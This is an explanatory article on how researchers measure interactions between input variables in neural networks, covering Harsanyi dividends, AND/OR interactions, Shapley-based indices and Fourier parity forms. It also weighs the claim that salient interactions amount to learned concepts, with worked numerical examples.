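# Interactions between input variables and the concepts that neural networks encode

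## What does it mean for input variables to interact?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. It takes in numbers that encode a sentence, a photograph or a row of a table, and it outputs other numbers, such as a probability for each possible label. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down the rules a trained network follows, and it has far too many parameters to read, so in much research on explaining networks, researchers change part of an input and record what happens to the output.

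The simplest way to see how a network's output depends on its input is to change one part of the input at a time, but the output often depends on combinations of parts. In a film review, "never" and "fails" are both negative words, yet "never fails" is praise. Two parts of an input interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. Since 2021, a group led by Quanshi Zhang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has measured these joint effects in many kinds of network and has argued that the few strong ones are concepts the network has learned. Judging that claim requires knowing what the researchers measure, and nearly every part of the measurement involves a choice.

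### The score, the variables and the mask

A network with a thousand possible labels puts out a thousand numbers, and a language model puts out one for every entry in its vocabulary. Measuring an effect requires a single number, so the analyst picks one. That number is the score, written v. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, suggest the log odds of the correct label for tasks with several labels:

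v = log( p / (1 − p) )

Here p is the probability that the network assigns to the label. Log odds are negative when p is below 0.5, 0 when p is 0.5, about 2.2 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.99. They are preferred to plain probabilities because a probability cannot exceed 1. If one word raises p from 0.5 to 0.9, a second word cannot raise it by another 0.4, but log odds can keep rising. For a language model, the analyst can use the log odds of one particular next word.

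The analyst also decides what counts as one part of the input, or input variable. It can be a word, a phrase, an image patch or a table column. "Her acting never fails to impress" has six variables if each word is one variable. Larger inputs need coarser units. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) uses ten words or phrases from each prompt, ten patches from each image, and nine regions from each three-dimensional point cloud (a shape stored as a set of points in space). These small numbers limit the computation, because there are 2ⁿ ways to keep some of n variables and remove the rest. That makes 64 versions of the six-word sentence, 1,024 versions of a ten-variable input and over a million versions of a twenty-variable input.

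Most networks cannot process an input with a variable missing, so the analyst removes a variable by masking it, which means replacing it with a fixed baseline value that represents its absence. For text, this is usually a special token that carries no content. Li and Zhang used the variable's average over the whole dataset for tables and photographs, zero for handwritten digits (where zero is the black background), and the centre of the cloud for point clouds. None of these replacements is quite the same as removing the variable. For example, a face with a flat patch of average colour over the nose is an odd picture, and the training data may not have included anything like it. In *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021, later presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2023), Ren, Li and colleagues call the choice of the best baseline an open problem.

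### Why a credit for each word misleads

The most popular tools for explaining single outputs, including SHAP and LIME, assign each input variable an attribution, which is a number representing its share of the output score. For text, this gives a list of words with a number beside each, which a reader would naturally take as a description of what each word does.

Measuring a word's effect by masking it alone can mislead when words interact. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, Erginbas and colleagues, 2024) examines the film review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", using a version of the language model BERT tuned to judge sentiment. The model scored the sentence +0.98, where positive numbers mean a favourable review. Masking "never" lowered the score to −0.96. The analysis found strong negative effects for "never" and "fails" individually, and a strong positive effect for the two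 together. The masking comparison alone would instead give "never" an effect of +1.94, as if the word were high praise.

An attribution has no separate term for that last effect, so it has to assign the credit to the individual words. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) note in *SPEX*, a later paper from the same Berkeley group, that per-word methods give positive credit to both "never" and "fails". Someone who trusted those attributions would expect "fails" to raise the score of other reviews too, and would be badly wrong about "Her acting fails to impress".

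*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, describes a case where the mistake mattered for fixing an error. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini about a modified trolley problem, the thought experiment in which someone can divert a runaway trolley by pulling a lever. They had removed the moral dilemma, so that "True" was plainly the right answer, but the model answered correctly only 8% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to individual occurrences of the word "trolley", but replacing them with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. An analysis of interactions found that two occurrences of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", had a strong joint effect. When the researchers replaced all four words with synonyms, the failure rate dropped to near zero. The example covers only one prompt and one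 model, but the researchers did test the explanation by changing the input.

### The definition for two variables

Suppose an input has exactly two variables. There are four versions of it, and the interaction effect combines their scores:

interaction = v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

"First only" means that the first variable is present and the second is masked. The formula takes what the first variable adds when the second is present and subtracts what it adds when the second is masked. If the result is zero, the first variable adds the same amount in both cases, and separate credits for the two variables fully account for their combined effect.

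The table shows two examples. In the additive one, the variables are the words "clever" and "lovely" in the review "The plot is clever and the music is lovely", and the scores are invented log odds. In the other, the variables are "never" and "fails", and the other four words of the sentence stay in place throughout. Kang and colleagues reported the scores +0.98 and −0.96; the other two are invented to complete the example.

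| Variables left unmasked | "clever", "lovely" | "never", "fails" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| First only | 1.70 | −0.70 |
| Second only | 2.00 | −0.96 |
| Both | 3.20 | 0.98 |
| Interaction | 0.00 | 3.14 |

"Clever" adds 1.20 whether or not "lovely" is there, so the interaction is 3.20 − 1.70 − 2.00 + 0.50 = 0. For "never" and "fails", the interaction is 0.98 + 0.70 + 0.96 + 0.50 = 3.14. "Never" by itself lowers the score by 1.20, and "fails" by itself lowers it by 1.46. If the two effects added up, the full sentence would score −2.16. It scores 0.98, and the difference of 3.14 is the interaction between the two words.

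The misleading credits come from how SHAP divides the interaction. SHAP builds on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that splits an interaction between two variables evenly. Each word receives 1.57 on top of its own effect, so "never" gets −1.20 + 1.57 = +0.37 and "fails" gets −1.46 + 1.57 = +0.11. Both credits are positive, though each word alone lowers the score.

An interaction can be zero for one score and nonzero for another. Converting the four scores in the additive case from log odds to probabilities gives 0.62, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.96, and the same formula then gives about −0.14 instead of zero. The network and the review are unchanged, but the same increase in log odds raises a probability less when it is already close to 1. Any statement that two variables interact therefore needs to specify both the score and the baseline.

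Larger sets of variables can also interact. The number of variables in an interaction is its order. A single word's own effect is first-order, the effect of "never" and "fails" is second-order, and the four-word effect in the trolley problem is fourth-order. Ren and colleagues illustrate the third order with "sit down and take it easy", where "take", "it" and "easy" mean "calm down" only together. A general formula extends the two-variable definition to any set by subtracting what all the smaller subsets contribute. The six-word sentence has 15 pairs and 20 triples, and longer sentences have many more.

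An interaction can be positive or negative. Li and Zhang measured the motorbike score of a network that recognises objects from point clouds. The light, the front wheel and the middle of the frame jointly raised the score on all five samples they displayed. The handle, the front wheel and the front of the frame jointly lowered it on most samples, although all three are parts of a motorbike. A negative interaction means that the parts together contribute less to the score than expected from their smaller combinations, which can happen simply because they repeat the same information.

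### Where the idea comes from

The four-term formula is much older than neural networks. Statisticians know it from factorial experiments, which Ronald Fisher and Frank Yates developed for agricultural field trials in England in the 1920s and 1930s. In such a trial, some plots get nitrogen, some get potash, some get both and some get neither. The interaction is the effect on yield of applying both fertilisers, minus the sum of the effects of applying each alone. Masking a word in a network's input corresponds to withholding a fertiliser from a plot.

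Game theorists arrived at the same quantity by studying cooperative games, in which players form coalitions and v is the amount that each coalition can earn. For two players, the game theorist Hart writes the surplus from cooperation as v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}); the fourth term drops out because an empty coalition earns nothing. John Harsanyi generalized this surplus to coalitions of any size and called it a dividend. In *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game* (Harsanyi, 1963), players bargain over these dividends. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, is what each player receives when every coalition divides its dividend equally; the even split of 3.14 between "never" and "fails" is the smallest example of such a division.

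Researchers were looking for interactions in machine-learning models by 2008, and from about 2018 several teams were measuring them in neural networks. Ren and colleagues then adopted Harsanyi's dividend unchanged, with the input variables as the players and the network's score as the earnings.

### The claim that interactions are concepts

Ren and colleagues reported that a well-trained network's score on a given input breaks down into the effects of a small number of interactions, which they called "concepts". This claim was new and much bolder than the formula. The group's other papers use various names for these interactions, including "causal patterns" and "symbolic patterns". A neutral term is "salient interaction", meaning an interaction whose absolute effect exceeds a stated threshold.

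Li and Zhang explain the idea with the sentence "he is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner. A network might have memorised that "green" and "hand" belong together, they suggest, so that the pair pushes the score towards the meaning "beginner". Mask either word and the effect disappears. "Green" on its own is a colour and "hand" on its own is a part of the body. If a network treats the two as a unit in this way, it is tempting to say that it has learned the phrase, and from there it is a short step to saying that it has the concept. (The sentence is an illustration; Li and Zhang report no scores for it.)

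It is disputed whether these interactions represent concepts that the network encodes. Interaction effects are defined so that they always add up to the network's score, even if its parameters are random. The sum alone therefore cannot show that a network has learned anything. Li and Zhang raise this problem themselves. They call the claim that interactions represent concepts "too counter-intuitive" to accept on the existing support, and ask whether the effects might be "just a mathematical game without clear meanings". They were more confident after their own experiments, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2023, but still concluded that it was hard to call interactions an essential explanation of a network. By 2026, Zhang and colleagues were less reserved, describing the interactions as primitive inference patterns that emerge across a broad class of networks and tasks.

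Zhang is an author of all three papers, and his group at Shanghai Jiao Tong produced most of the work behind the claim, including most of the experiments that test it. Much of the evidence therefore depends on the same habits of choosing variables, baselines and thresholds. This doesn't count against the results, but it gives extra weight to measurements from other groups, such as the one at Berkeley.

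It matters whether the salient interactions are few, stable and meaningful to people. If a network needed most of the 1,024 possible subsets of ten variables, the explanation would be about as long as the table of scores it was supposed to explain. If the list changed completely with a new photograph of the same kind of object, a second network trained for the same task or a slightly different baseline, it would be hard to call its entries concepts that the network encodes. Even a short, stable list could consist of combinations that a person wouldn't recognise as anything, such as a patch of cheek with a corner of the background.

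## How is the effect of a group of inputs calculated?

The analyst runs the network once for every way of masking the input variables and records each score in a table. Three variables require eight runs. The analyst then calculates the interactions from these scores using arithmetic, without running the network again.

Write v(12) for the score when variables 1 and 2 stay in place and the analyst masks everything else, and v(none) for the score with every variable masked. Here is an invented table for an input with three variables:

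| Unmasked | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score v | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

### From scores to effects

The easiest method works upwards from the smallest sets. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *HarsanyiNet*, define the effect of a set S, written I(S), as the score for S, minus v(none), minus the effects of all the smaller sets inside S. A single variable has no smaller sets inside it, so its effect is just the change in the score:

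I(1) = 1 − 0 = 1
I(2) = 0 − 0 = 0
I(3) = 0.5 − 0 = 0.5

For each pair, subtract the effects of its two members. For the triple, subtract the effects of all the single variables and all the pairs:

I(12) = 3 − 1 − 0 = 2
I(13) = 1.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 0
I(23) = 0.5 − 0 − 0.5 = 0
I(123) = 4.5 − (1 + 0 + 0.5) − (2 + 0 + 0) = 1

Variable 2 has no effect alone, but it raises the score by 2 when variable 1 is present. The effects of variables 1 and 3 simply add together. Having all three variables present adds 1 more point that no smaller group accounts for.

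The Harsanyi dividend gives the same numbers in one step:

I(S) = sum over all T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T)

Here T runs through every subset of S, from the empty set to S itself, and |S| is the number of variables in S. A score has a plus sign if T lacks an even number of S's variables and a minus sign if it lacks an odd number. For the triple, this comes to:

I(123) = v(123) − v(12) − v(13) − v(23) + v(1) + v(2) + v(3) − v(none)
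= 4.5 − 3 − 1.5 − 0.5 + 1 + 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 1

The signs alternate because the subtractions overlap. Variable 1's own effect is part of v(123), v(12) and v(13). Subtracting both v(12) and v(13) from v(123) removes it once too often, so the formula adds v(1) back. The effect of the pair 1 and 2 is part of only v(123) and v(12), so subtracting v(12) removes it. Only the effect of the full set remains. With two variables, the formula reduces to the four-term one that statisticians used for fertilisers.

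### Why the effects always add up

Choose any variables to leave unmasked and add up the effects of all the sets inside that choice. The total is always the score. With variables 1 and 3 unmasked, the effects are 1, 0.5 and 0, which add up to v(13) = 1.5. With everything unmasked, 1 + 0.5 + 2 + 1 = 4.5. In general:

v(T) = sum over all S ⊆ T of I(S)

The sum includes the effect of the empty set, which is v(none). Zhang's group calls this property "universal matching". *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a full proof.

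Replacing each I(S) in the sum with its formula gives a sum of scores v(L), one for each choice of a set S within T and a set L within S, each with a plus or minus sign. The score v(T) occurs only once, when S is also T, and its sign is plus. If L is smaller than T, then some variable j is in T but not in L. The sets S that lie between L and T come in pairs that differ only in whether they contain j. The sizes of the two sets in a pair differ by one, so v(L) has a plus sign for one and a minus sign for the other. These terms cancel, and only v(T) remains in the sum.

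(Qin and colleagues count the sets instead of pairing them. If T has k variables that L lacks, the signs add up to (1 − 1)^k, which is zero unless k is zero.)

The proof works for any scores, not just those from a network. For example, suppose the table is filled from left to right with the first eight digits of pi, 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6. The formula gives −2, 1 and −2 for the single variables, 3, 10 and 0 for the pairs, and −7 for the triple. Adding these to v(none) = 3 gives 6, which matches the score for all three variables. This match doesn't show that pi encodes a concept made of variables 1 and 3, and a perfect match is no better evidence of concepts when the scores come from a network.

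This identity led Li and Zhang to worry that interactions may be only a mathematical game, so they looked for other evidence. If the formula only rearranges the scores, they argue, then an interaction that is salient in one input probably won't be salient in another. Ren and colleagues put more weight on the identity, saying it guarantees that the interactions encode "the same logic" as the network. Qin and colleagues likewise treat it as theoretical support for regarding interactions as the patterns that make up a language model's internal logic. These conclusions don't follow from the identity, because two calculations can agree on every output and reach it by entirely different steps. The agreement also covers only the masked versions of one input, with one choice of baseline.

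The identity shows that the list is complete, meaning that an analyst can recover the whole table of scores from the effects. Ten attributions can't reproduce 1,024 scores unless the variables don't interact. Only one list of AND effects matches the table. The effect of a single variable has to be the change from v(none), and once the smaller effects are fixed, only one value for each larger effect matches the table.

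### Axioms and Shapley values

The dividend also satisfies a number of axioms, which are conditions that game theorists consider reasonable for sharing out credit. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, list seven. One of them, called efficiency, is the matching identity for the full input. The others that matter most for reading a list of interactions are these:

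- **Linearity.** If a score is the sum of two networks' scores, each effect is the sum of the two networks' effects.
- **Dummy.** A variable that adds the same amount whatever else is unmasked has no interaction with any other variable.
- **Symmetry.** If swapping two variables never changes the score, their interactions with the other variables are equal.
- **Interaction distribution.** If a function outputs some number c whenever all the variables in a set are unmasked, and 0 otherwise, then that set has the effect c and every other set has zero.
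- **Recursion.** Adding a variable to a set gives an effect equal to the set's effect with that variable present, minus its effect with that variable masked.

The interaction distribution axiom gives the "AND interaction" its name, because the formula recovers a pure AND rule exactly. Under the recursion axiom, a higher-order effect is the amount by which one variable changes the interaction between the others. In the three-variable example, the interaction between variables 1 and 2 is 2 when variable 3 is masked and 4.5 − 1.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 3 when it is present. The difference of 1 is the third-order effect, I(123). The axioms hold for any table of scores, even one filled with arbitrary numbers, so they support the choice of formula but not the claim about concepts.

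Shapley values, which divide each interaction equally among its members, come out of the same list:

Variable 1: 1 + 2/2 + 1/3 = 2.33
Variable 2: 0 + 2/2 + 1/3 = 1.33
Variable 3: 0.5 + 1/3 = 0.83

The three values add up to 4.5. The textbook definition of the Shapley value looks different but gives the same values. Under that definition, we unmask the variables one at a time, in every possible order, and average what each one adds. Variable 3 adds 1.5 in the two orders where it comes last and 0.5 in the other four, so its average is 0.83.

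*HarsanyiNet* applies this link in a network where each internal unit is active only if every variable in a particular set is unmasked. Exact Shapley values can be calculated from the units' outputs after a single run, whereas an ordinary network would need a run for every masked version of the input.

Shapley values contain much less information than the interactions. A network that just added 2.33, 1.33 and 0.83 for the three variables would have the same three Shapley values, even though its variables would not interact.

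### Why one OR needs so many ANDs

The dividend suits "never fails", where the effect depends on both words. Li and Zhang give a different kind of example, "I think this movie is boring and disappointing", in which either word is enough to signal a bad review. If either word lowers the score by 2 and adding the other changes nothing, the four scores are 0, −2, −2 and −2. The AND effects are then −2 for each word and +2 for the pair. The +2 corrects for counting the same complaint twice and doesn't mean that the words together express praise.

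The number of corrections grows quickly. Let x be 1 for an unmasked variable and 0 for a masked one. An OR over m variables equals

1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) … (1 − xₘ)

because the product is 1 only when every variable is masked. Multiplying it out gives one AND term for every non-empty subset of the variables, with a plus sign for odd sizes and a minus sign for even sizes. That makes 2^m − 1 terms, which is three for two variables, seven for three and 1,023 for ten. A network that followed one very simple rule ("give a low score if any of these ten words is present") would therefore have every possible AND interaction, all equally strong.

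OR interactions were the remedy. Their formula is:

I_or(S) = −(sum over all T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(everything except T))

This is the dividend with masked and unmasked inputs swapped and the sign changed. Qin and colleagues prove the equivalence by treating the baseline values as the input and the real input as the mask. For the boring and disappointing film, the formula gives an OR interaction of −2 for the pair of words and zero for each word separately.

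The OR effects also match every score if the sum includes each set with at least one unmasked variable, and Li and Zhang prove that, like the AND effects, they are the only such list that does. But an OR-only list has the opposite weakness, because it needs 2^m − 1 ORs to express a single AND over m variables. Written entirely as ORs, the three-variable example has effects of 4, 3 and 1.5 for the single variables, −3, −1 and −1 for the pairs, and 1 for the triple. The number of interactions therefore depends on the notation, since the same scores have four nonzero effects when written as ANDs and seven when written as ORs.

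### Splitting the score into two parts

A network may well combine both kinds of rule, so the researchers use both at once. They divide each score into two parts, calculate AND effects from one part and OR effects from the other, and look for the division that gives the simplest result:

v_and(T) = ½ v(T) + γ(T)
v_or(T) = ½ v(T) − γ(T)

Every masked version of the input has its own adjustable number γ(T). Whatever its value, the two parts add up to v(T), so the matching identity survives any division at all. A computer then adjusts the γ values to make the total absolute effect, the sum of all |I_and(S)| and |I_or(S)|, as small as possible. Here is what three possible divisions give for the boring and disappointing film:

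| Division of the score | AND effects | OR effects | Total absolute effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AND | −2, −2, +2 | none | 6 |
| Half and half (γ = 0) | −1, −1, +1 | −1 | 4 |
| All OR | none | −2 | 2 |

The procedure selects the last row, which is also the sensible description. Minimising a sum of absolute values, a standard statistical technique known as the lasso, pushes small numbers to zero. The researchers' actual goal is to find the smallest number of interactions, but Ren and colleagues found that too difficult to optimise directly.

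Most versions of the procedure also allow a small mismatch with the network's scores. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs*. If each score contains a little random noise, the effect of a set of k variables combines the noise from 2^k scores. This noise accumulates whether the scores are added or subtracted, so its variance is 2^k times as large as in a single score. For an interaction among ten variables, the typical error is 32 times as large, so a little noise in the scores can look like a strong interaction.

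In their technical note, Li and Zhang suggest a tolerance of 5% of the difference between the score for the full input and the score with everything masked. Zhang and colleagues use 2% of that difference, averaged over inputs. Matching then holds only to within the tolerance. Two papers from 2026 still use the same basic method. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* applies the γ division, and *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* also subtracts a noise term from each score before the division.

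### The split is not unique

Each table of scores has exactly one list of AND effects, but more than one list can fit the same table when OR effects are also allowed. Ten variables then have 2,046 possible effects besides the baseline score, and only 1,023 other scores to determine them. Chen and colleagues give the example of a small logical function that ends in "x₄ OR x₅". One description of the function uses three ANDs and one OR. Another replaces the OR with x₄ + x₅ − (x₄ AND x₅) and uses six ANDs. Both descriptions give the correct output for every input.

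Minimising the total absolute effect selects the shorter description in that case, but in other cases two descriptions can have the same total. In the review "The plot is clever and the music is lovely", suppose "clever" adds 1.20, "lovely" adds 1.50 and the two don't interact, so the total absolute effect is 2.70. The same scores can also be described with an OR interaction of 1.20, an AND interaction of 1.20 and a separate effect of 0.30 for "lovely". "Clever" alone still adds 1.20, "lovely" alone 1.50 and both together 2.70, and the total absolute effect is still 2.70.

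The effects have to add up to 2.70, so no list that matches exactly can have a smaller total. The procedure therefore does not favor a list with no interactions over a list with two strong ones. A search that starts from γ = 0, as the technical note recommends, begins at a minimum with no interaction between the words, but a search that starts elsewhere may end at the list with two strong interactions.

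The problem also arises in real networks. Chen and colleagues ran the fitting procedure twice on a version of BERT that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. Both runs used the same sentence and the same objective, but different starting values for γ. The 100 strongest interactions from each run had an overlap of only 21%. It is hard to regard an interaction as something the network encodes if it disappears when the starting values change.

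Chen and colleagues justify looking for the sparsest list by Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. This is a reasonable way to choose a description, but it doesn't show that the network works in the simplest way. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their objective is "designed to encourage sparsity", and that AND and OR interactions are not the only way to represent what a network does.

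### How far the procedure favours short lists

Researchers have shortened the list by adjusting the baseline values as well as the γ values. Ren and colleagues started each baseline value at the variable's average and kept it within a small distance of that average. They call this the "safest" way to make the interactions sparser, because the match stays exact whatever the baseline. For the same reason, the match can't show whether one baseline represents absence better than another.

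The list of effects would shorten somewhat even if the scores were meaningless. If the table for ten variables held random numbers and the effects had to match them exactly, at least one of the lists with the smallest possible total would have no more than 1,023 nonzero effects out of 2,046, by a basic result in linear programming. Half the possible interactions can therefore be zero even when the scores have no pattern. A further reduction to a few dozen would have to come mainly from regularities in the scores.

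## Do different definitions and settings give the same interactions?

Only one list of AND effects matches a given table of scores, but formulas other than the dividend can also turn the table into interactions. The table itself depends on which score, baseline values and input variables the analyst chooses.

### Four definitions, one table of scores

In the three-variable example, the dividend gives variables 1 and 3 no interaction: I(13) = 0. That figure comes from the scores with variable 2 masked. With variable 2 present, the same four-term formula gives

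v(123) − v(12) − v(23) + v(2) = 4.5 − 3 − 0.5 + 0 = 1

So variables 1 and 3 interact when variable 2 is present and not when it is absent. Summarizing the pair's interaction in a single number requires weighting each situation, and the definitions differ mainly in the weights they use. The dividend puts all the weight on the case where all other variables are masked.

*An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players* (Roubens and Grabisch, 1999) derived the Shapley interaction index from a set of axioms. The index for variables 1 and 3 treats them as a single player and averages the formula over random orderings of the players, with the variables before the pair unmasked and those after it masked. Variable 2 comes before the pair half the time, so the index is 0.5. The index for a pair also equals the Shapley value of one member with the other always present, minus its Shapley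 value with the other always absent. Variable 1 has a Shapley value of 2.5 with variable 3 present and 2 with it absent, which again gives 0.5.

Because of this link, the Shapley values of the three single variables already add up to the whole score of 4.5, but the index also assigns amounts to the pairs and the triple. In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, a 2019 paper from Google, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal object that the results can exaggerate interactions or give them the wrong sign. They require the effects to add up to the score and drop the link to Shapley values. In their index, the analyst chooses a maximum set size k. Sets smaller than k keep their dividends, and the dividend of any set larger than k is split evenly among its subsets of size k. With k = 2, the triple's effect of 1 gives each pair an extra 1/3.

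Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, complain that this rule favours the largest sets on the list at the expense of the smaller ones. Their own index treats the problem as one of prediction. It looks for the effects, up to a chosen order, whose sums come closest to the scores of all the masked versions, and it requires an exact match for the full input and the fully masked one. (The fit gives some masked versions more weight than others, though with three variables the six partly masked versions count equally.)

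The four definitions give the following values for the same eight scores, with the last two limited to pairs:

| Variables | Dividend | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.33 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 1, 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.33 | 2.5 |
| 1, 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 2, 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
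| Sum | 4.5 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The pair of variables 1 and 2 ranks first in all four. The results differ in nearly every other respect, including whether variable 2 has a positive effect, a negative effect or none.

Much of the disagreement is about how to handle the three-variable interaction when only single variables and pairs are allowed. Deleting it from the dividends leaves seven of the eight scores correct and the full input wrong by 1. Shapley-Taylor gets the full input and the single variables right but misses each pair's score by 0.33. Faith-Shap spreads the error across all six partly masked versions, missing each by 0.17. If the maximum order rises to three, no interaction is left out, and Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap both return the dividends. The Shapley interaction index still gives different values. For a pure AND of ten variables with an effect of 1, it assigns a nonzero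 value to all 1,023 nonempty subsets, and those values add up to 186.

The choice matters in practice because nobody can list every interaction in a long text. In *SPEX*, Kang and colleagues tested how well each index predicts a network's scores on 10,000 randomly masked versions of a film review. They used R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. For reviews of 8 to 15 words, with no sets larger than pairs, Faith-Shap reached 0.93 and Shapley-Taylor 0.72. For reviews of 16 to 31 words, the figures were 0.89 and 0.46. These are estimates from samples of masked versions, made with different estimation methods, so the definitions may not account for the whole gap. (Shapley-Taylor with triples scored −711 on the longer reviews, which probably says more about the estimation than about the index.)

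Ren and colleagues tested how well each method finds known interactions, and the dividend did much better than the others. They used functions such as y = x₁x₃ + x₃x₄x₅ + x₄x₆, where each x is 0 or 1, and counted the set of variables in each product as a correct interaction. They compared the list of correct sets with an equally long list of each method's top-ranked sets. The score was the share of all listed sets that appeared on both lists. On one collection of functions, the dividend scored 1.00, the Shapley interaction index 0.61, and Shapley-Taylor 0.27 with pairs and 0.55 with triples.

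But the dividend was bound to recover these functions exactly, because a product of zeros and ones is an AND. Shapley-Taylor limited to pairs can't assign a value to the triple x₃x₄x₅, so it gives 1/3 to each pair inside it. The results for two networks trained to imitate functions made of ANDs and ORs are more informative. The dividend scored 0.97 and 0.98 on these, and the Shapley interaction index scored 0.87 and 0.90. The dividend usually recovers rules of this kind when a network has learned them, but this doesn't establish that networks trained on reviews or photographs learn such rules.

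### AND functions and parity functions

Many staircases have a light with a switch at each end, and the light is on when exactly one switch is up. This rule is awkward to write as a sum of ANDs, which needs three terms: +1 for each switch and −2 for the pair. It is simplest to write with functions that depend on parity, meaning whether a count is odd or even, because the light itself depends on the parity of the number of switches that are up.

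The parity function for a set of variables outputs +1 if an even number of them are unmasked and −1 if an odd number are. Any table of scores is a weighted sum of parity functions:

v(T) = sum over all S of (−1)^|S ∩ T| · F(S)

Here |S ∩ T| is the number of unmasked variables in S, and the weight F(S) is the Fourier coefficient of S. This coefficient is calculated by multiplying each score in the table by the parity function's output and averaging the results. Like the AND form, this form has one coefficient for every set, and the coefficients reproduce every score.

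"Never fails" looks quite different in the AND and parity forms. With the partly invented scores used earlier, the AND effects are −1.20 for "never", −1.46 for "fails" and 3.14 for the pair. The corresponding Fourier coefficients in the parity form are −0.185, −0.055 and 0.785, with a constant of −0.045. The AND form therefore has three strong effects, while the parity form has one, which amounts to the rule that the review is favourable if it contains both words or neither, and unfavourable if it contains just one.

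The gap widens quickly with more variables. Suppose a light has m switches and is on (1) when an odd number of them are up, and off (0) otherwise. In the parity form, this takes a constant of ½ and one coefficient of −½. To get the AND form, write the parity function as a product:

(−1)^(x₁ + … + xₘ) = (1 − 2x₁)(1 − 2x₂) … (1 − 2xₘ)

Multiplying this out gives a term for every subset of the switches. After the factor of −½, a set of k switches has the effect (−2)^(k−1), so single switches have effect 1, pairs −2 and triples 4. All 2^m − 1 non-empty sets therefore have nonzero effects. With ten switches there are 1,023 of these effects, and the largest in magnitude is −512, even though the light's output is always 0 or 1.

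Conversely, the parity form splits an AND into many small coefficients. Each x equals (1 − (−1)^x)/2, so an AND of m variables is a product of m such factors. Multiplying them out gives 2^m coefficients, each of size 1/2^m. A single AND of ten variables becomes 1,024 coefficients of size about 0.001. Even the three-variable example, which has four nonzero AND effects, has eight nonzero Fourier coefficients.

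Whether a network has "few interactions" therefore depends on the set of functions used to describe it. If fifty ANDs and ORs are enough to reproduce a network's scores, the network has regularities that suit ANDs and ORs. Reproducing the same scores with parity functions may take far more terms, while for another network it may take far fewer. One can reasonably prefer ANDs because people find them easier to read, but that preference is about explanations and isn't based on the network. A phrase that works only when all its words are present is familiar, whereas outside of negation it is hard to think of a sentence whose meaning depends on whether it has an odd number of certain words.

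### Why noise affects the two forms differently

Most networks return the same score if they receive the same input twice, so "noise" here means small, irregular differences between the scores of masked versions that no short list of rules would explain. Suppose each score includes an independent error with variance σ².

The variance of a weighted sum of independent errors is the sum of their variances, each multiplied by the square of its weight. All 2^|S| weights in the dividend I(S) are +1 or −1, so its error has the variance of 2^|S| · σ² mentioned earlier. For a set of ten variables, the typical error is 32σ.

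A Fourier coefficient uses all 2ⁿ scores but averages them, with weights of +1/2ⁿ or −1/2ⁿ. The squared weights add up to 1/2ⁿ, so the variance is σ²/2ⁿ. With ten variables, every coefficient has a typical error of σ/32, whatever the size of its set.

This is not quite the thousandfold improvement it seems, because the coefficients can be smaller too. An AND of ten variables with an effect of 1 has an error of 32σ in the AND form. In the parity form, each of its coefficients is 1/1,024 and has an error of σ/32, which is the same ratio of signal to noise. The advantage comes when a few coefficients are large. The analyst can then discard the small ones, which are mostly noise, and convert the rest to AND effects:

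I(S) = (−2)^|S| · (sum over all T ⊇ S of F(T))

Converting all the coefficients without discarding any would just return the noisy AND effects.

Kang and colleagues at Berkeley had an earlier method that searched directly for AND interactions. They say it failed in practice because the AND form amplified noise, so *SPEX* searches for Fourier coefficients first. They also found that, when they fitted all interactions up to a given order, parity functions usually predicted the scores better than the AND-based fits of Tsai's group did.

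### The scale of the score

Suppose a network's log odds are −4 with two variables masked, −2 with either one present and 0 with both. Each variable adds 2 whether or not the other is there, so the interaction is 0 + 2 + 2 − 4 = 0. The matching probabilities are 0.018, 0.119, 0.119 and 0.5, and the formula then gives

0.5 − 0.119 − 0.119 + 0.018 = 0.28

Converting log odds to probability produced a negative interaction for "clever" and "lovely", but here it produces a positive one. The curve that links the two scales gets steeper up to a probability of 0.5 and flatter beyond it. Equal steps in log odds therefore produce growing steps in probability below 0.5, which looks like cooperation between the variables, and shrinking steps above 0.5, which looks like redundancy. An analyst working with probabilities could conclude that a network combines evidence differently in doubtful and confident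 cases, even though it only adds the evidence on the log-odds scale.

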